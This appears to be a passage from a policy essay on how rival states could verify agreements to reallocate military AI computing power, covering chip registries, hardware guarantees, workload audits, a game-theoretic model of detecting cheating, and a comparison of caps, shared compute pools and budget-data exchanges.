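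These ratings make sense. A finished model fits in a small file, and a developer can retrain it cheaply for a new purpose. Compute needs buildings and power, and production of the most advanced chips is fairly easy to trace because it depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Weapons are easier still. Hickey recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported placing Aegis, an American missile defence system, in the Black Sea because it could do little against Russia's long-range missiles.

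Hickey also expected armed forces to prefer older, tougher chips, which would help outsiders spot military ones. That preference probably holds for drones, but the Pentagon's 2026 request for data centres full of AI chips suggests that it doesn't hold for planning and intelligence. Reallocation therefore involves a part of military AI that outsiders find hard to recognise.

States could deliberately make military AI easier to recognise. In an essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies, and reject an "IAEA for AI". The cartel's members would build military AI differently from civilian AI, for instance on separate networks, with special chips or with a digital watermark. Companies would join partly to keep selling to governments.

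Such rules would suit reallocation rather badly. A chip made only for the military would be easy to count but less useful to a hospital. The marks would also identify only the systems of owners who obeyed the rule. An army could run an unmarked civilian model on unmarked civilian chips, and an inspector could not tell its data centre from a civilian one.

### Methods for checking compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so inspecting declared sites thoroughly achieves little if the state can hide others.

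**Registries and location checks.** A registry lists chips, their owners and their sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes extending it to chip factories, so that inspectors could follow chips from the start. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server could also help to show where the chip is. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away.

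Keeping a register is simple, but it would miss smuggled chips and any that a state made in secret. Even a perfect register would show where the chips were, but not what they were used for. The location check needs a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip, since another device could use a copied key to answer from somewhere else. Baker and colleagues expect hackers to be able to defeat the security features in today's chips.

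Inspectors visiting a data centre can count machines, look for tampering and check for undeclared cables. Governments already accept such visits to converted chemical weapons plants, where inspectors can take samples. A data centre leaves no chemical residue, and its users may be in another city, so inspectors could learn little about its purpose from visits alone. Visits would still help to confirm that a military site had closed.

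The operator would keep records of its chips' workloads, including fingerprints of the models, code and data used. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random and rerun parts of them on computers that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. They would also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If a cluster could perform 100 units of work and the records accounted for 97, at most 3 units could have gone undeclared.

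The records need to come from an independent source, which could be the chips themselves, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power. Devices and sensors might suit existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with each approach, including how to detect code written to deceive the re-running test. They also limit their study to thousands of chips working for months, and warn that small uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error. The use of one percent of a cluster would therefore be easy to miss.

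Confidential computing may partly solve the secrecy problem. This feature of some chips lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have examined, and get out only the result. An inspector could then run a test on a model and learn whether it passed without seeing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think current versions are probably too easy to hack to rely on in an agreement between rivals.

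Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put a small security processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip had done, or stop it from running jobs that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if two blocs can't agree on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave conflicting results.

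They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If a factory slips *n* compromised devices past the other checks and inspectors test one in a thousand:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.999^n

With 1,000 compromised devices the chance of detection is 63 percent, and with 3,000 it is 95 percent. That would probably deter anyone who needed thousands of chips, but it would not stop someone who needed only one compromised device to copy a powerful model.

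States have not agreed on such a device, and the chips already in use lack it. However, if every new chip had one from today and the world's compute doubled every ten months, the old chips would make up only about 8 percent of total compute in three years.

Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage need no new technology, so they are the verification methods closest to being ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Staff may be the best source on what the computing is used for, because an engineer usually knows whether the end user is a hospital or an air force. A few trusted officers sharing a civilian cluster would be much harder to catch than a project with hundreds of employees.

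### Scale is easier to check than purpose

Most of these methods suit rules about how much computing a state does. One example is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would cap the number of operations used in training. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips and the hours they ran, without needing to know whether the model was for medicine or war.

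A cap on training would do little to stop an army from planning strikes, because planning uses models that are already trained. Inspectors of a reallocation agreement would also have to check inference and who benefited from it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which favours limiting only military compute, suggests that researchers first measure how extra compute affects autonomous weapons, battlefield decisions and strategic planning. If the danger rose steadily with compute, states could build a tamper-resistant system to monitor military computing across countries, but someone would still have to decide which computing is military. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, which suggests that a limit on compute would miss some dangerous uses.

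One way to test what computing power is used for would be to have a sealed program search the prompts for military content and report only the number of matches. It would catch obvious target lists, but a question about moving 200 lorries over a damaged bridge could come from an army or a relief agency.

Another possibility is to use hardware with built-in rules that allow it to run only models both states have approved. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins could be approved, for example, because it can't be used to plan an air campaign. But researchers would lose general-purpose language models, which are among the most useful models they could run, so the restriction would suit a specialised laboratory far better than a university.

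Inspectors could also check that civilian work happened instead of trying to prove that military work did not. If researchers confirmed that their jobs had used 95 percent of a cluster, at most 5 percent would be left for anything else. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, that 5 percent could still generate about 40 million AI answers a day, plenty for a planning staff, but training a large military model on it would be hard. I think this is the most promising approach because scientists, unlike armies, want to publish their work.

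### A clock on agreements

Inspection helps only if it finds cheating early enough for the other state to act. Gan's model of a pause estimates how much growing compute shortens that time. In the model, two countries pause the development of more advanced AI for 36 months, and the follower starts six months behind. The follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader, and learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of its progress at first. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so if it cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader.

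Both countries' compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, although the visible gap has not changed.

Gan combines this with a game. Honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1. Unlike the repeated game, which fixed the detection delay, this one makes detection a matter of luck. Inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, and a cheater they catch in time ends up in the race. If the response window is *w* months, cheating does not pay when:

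e^(−m × w) ≤ (2.5 − 1) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 0.68

So *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

| Month when cheating begins | Response window (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
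|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement is worth more than racing until month 18.9. If the countries also match each other's safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the date moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

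Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these months are not forecasts. They also depend on other inputs. Cooperation lasts only to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never begin at the original monitoring cost.

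The model may be too optimistic for two reasons. The monitoring that deters cheating in the game would catch a cheater in time in only 32 percent of cases, because that risk is enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A defence ministry might want much better odds. Gan also counts the money spent on monitoring but not the security a state loses by opening itself up, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. An increase of about 74 percent in the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement on its first day, and the loss of secrecy could easily be as large a burden as that increase.

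### What changes under reallocation

Civilian AI research would continue after reallocation, and an army could adopt the newest civilian model without breaking a promise to give up chips. Breaking that promise would mean taking civilian compute back, so the time other states had to respond would depend on how long the state needed to make that compute usable by its forces.

Loading military software would take hours. Approving a site to handle secret data and connecting it to military networks would probably take weeks or months, and rebuilding a team that had scattered could take longer. Two months seems a reasonable guess for how long a state that kept most of its staff would need to switch back.

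Putting two months into Gan's formula means inspectors would need to make 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as at the start of the pause. That would cost 5.2 at the original price, while the gain from cooperation is only 1.5.

But the gain from cheating would probably be smaller too. The armed forces own a few percent of American compute, and regaining it would not let a state overtake the world's best models. If successful cheating were worth 2.6 instead of 3.2, the rate of findings needed over a two-month window would fall to 0.03 a month, at a cost of about 0.9, and the agreement would work again. Cooperating might also be worth less, since each side would be giving up less, and that would leave less money for inspectors.

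In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe similarly think an agreement on AI is possible only if any secret advantage a state gains is limited and short-lived.

Fast conversion also helps the state that was cheated. If both states can turn civilian clusters to military use in two months, a state that discovers cheating after six months will be about six months behind and can start catching up at once. Earlier detection would shrink the cheater's lead. This holds only if the two states have similar civilian reserves. The larger American reserve would give Chinese officials more reason to fear a sudden reversal.

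The reserves will also keep growing, so an army would need a shrinking share of them to replace what it had given up, although those chips would matter less by then.

### Three designs compared

Rival states could start with a less ambitious measure than full reallocation. The table compares a cap on military-owned machines, a pledge to contribute computing power to a shared civilian pool, and an exchange of budget data.

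| | Cap on military-owned machines | Pledge to a shared pool | Exchanged budget data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side checks | Chips at military sites, and new orders | Computing time that researchers receive | Figures, against imports and visible construction |
| What a check could expose | Locations and size of secret facilities | Very little about the armed forces | Spending priorities |
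| Does military compute fall? | Owned compute does | Not necessarily | No |
| Easiest way round it | Renting from companies | Buying replacements | Leaving spending out |
| How a state could reverse it | Calling on civilian compute | Withdrawing its machines | Ending the exchange |

Of the three measures, only a cap would directly reduce what the armed forces own. It would also bring foreign inspectors closest to secret work, although they would only need to count chips. The two governments could limit this exposure by counting chips as they left the factory and letting inspectors visit a few randomly chosen military sites. Checking new orders would matter more than checking old machines.

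The cap has a large loophole because a military that reached it could rent more computing power. Closing this loophole would require cloud companies to report the maximum capacity in their military contracts. American companies might do this if a law required it, but China's military could get computing power through military–civil fusion without any contract to report.

A shared computing pool would avoid most of the inspection problem, because nobody would need to enter a military site. If two governments each pledged 100,000 H100-equivalents to a centre that served scientists from both countries, each pledge would deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year at 40 percent of top speed. Managers from both sides could confirm this output with test jobs, and researchers would complain if the machines were slow. Secret work would also be awkward on a computer that the rival's engineers helped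 to run.

One pledge would be worth $2 billion to $4 billion at $20,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, and would equal roughly 11 to 23 percent of the chips that the Pentagon's planned data centres might hold. But the checks would show only that the pool had received its machines. A government could buy new machines for the pool and leave its military computing power untouched, much as Eisenhower's uranium bank would have let a state deposit material while it made more.

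A pool in a third country would be harder for either government to take back. The host would have to keep both governments' trust, and the United States would need to relax its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips.

Budget data would be the easiest evidence to exchange and the easiest to falsify. Even an accurate figure could mislead if it left out rented compute or spending by civilian ministries. Analysts could check the figures against chip shipments, power connections and satellite photographs of new buildings. For example, if a government reported $1 billion for AI hardware and its armed forces opened a site with room for 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $4 billion to $8 billion to fill, its rival could ask about the discrepancy.

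The two governments could combine these designs. Negotiators could take a starting figure from budget data, and the machines could go into a pool that both sides could see. A cap on new military purchases would then stop either side from replacing what it had pledged. The pool could begin before the governments agreed on how to count rented compute, which would probably take them the longest.
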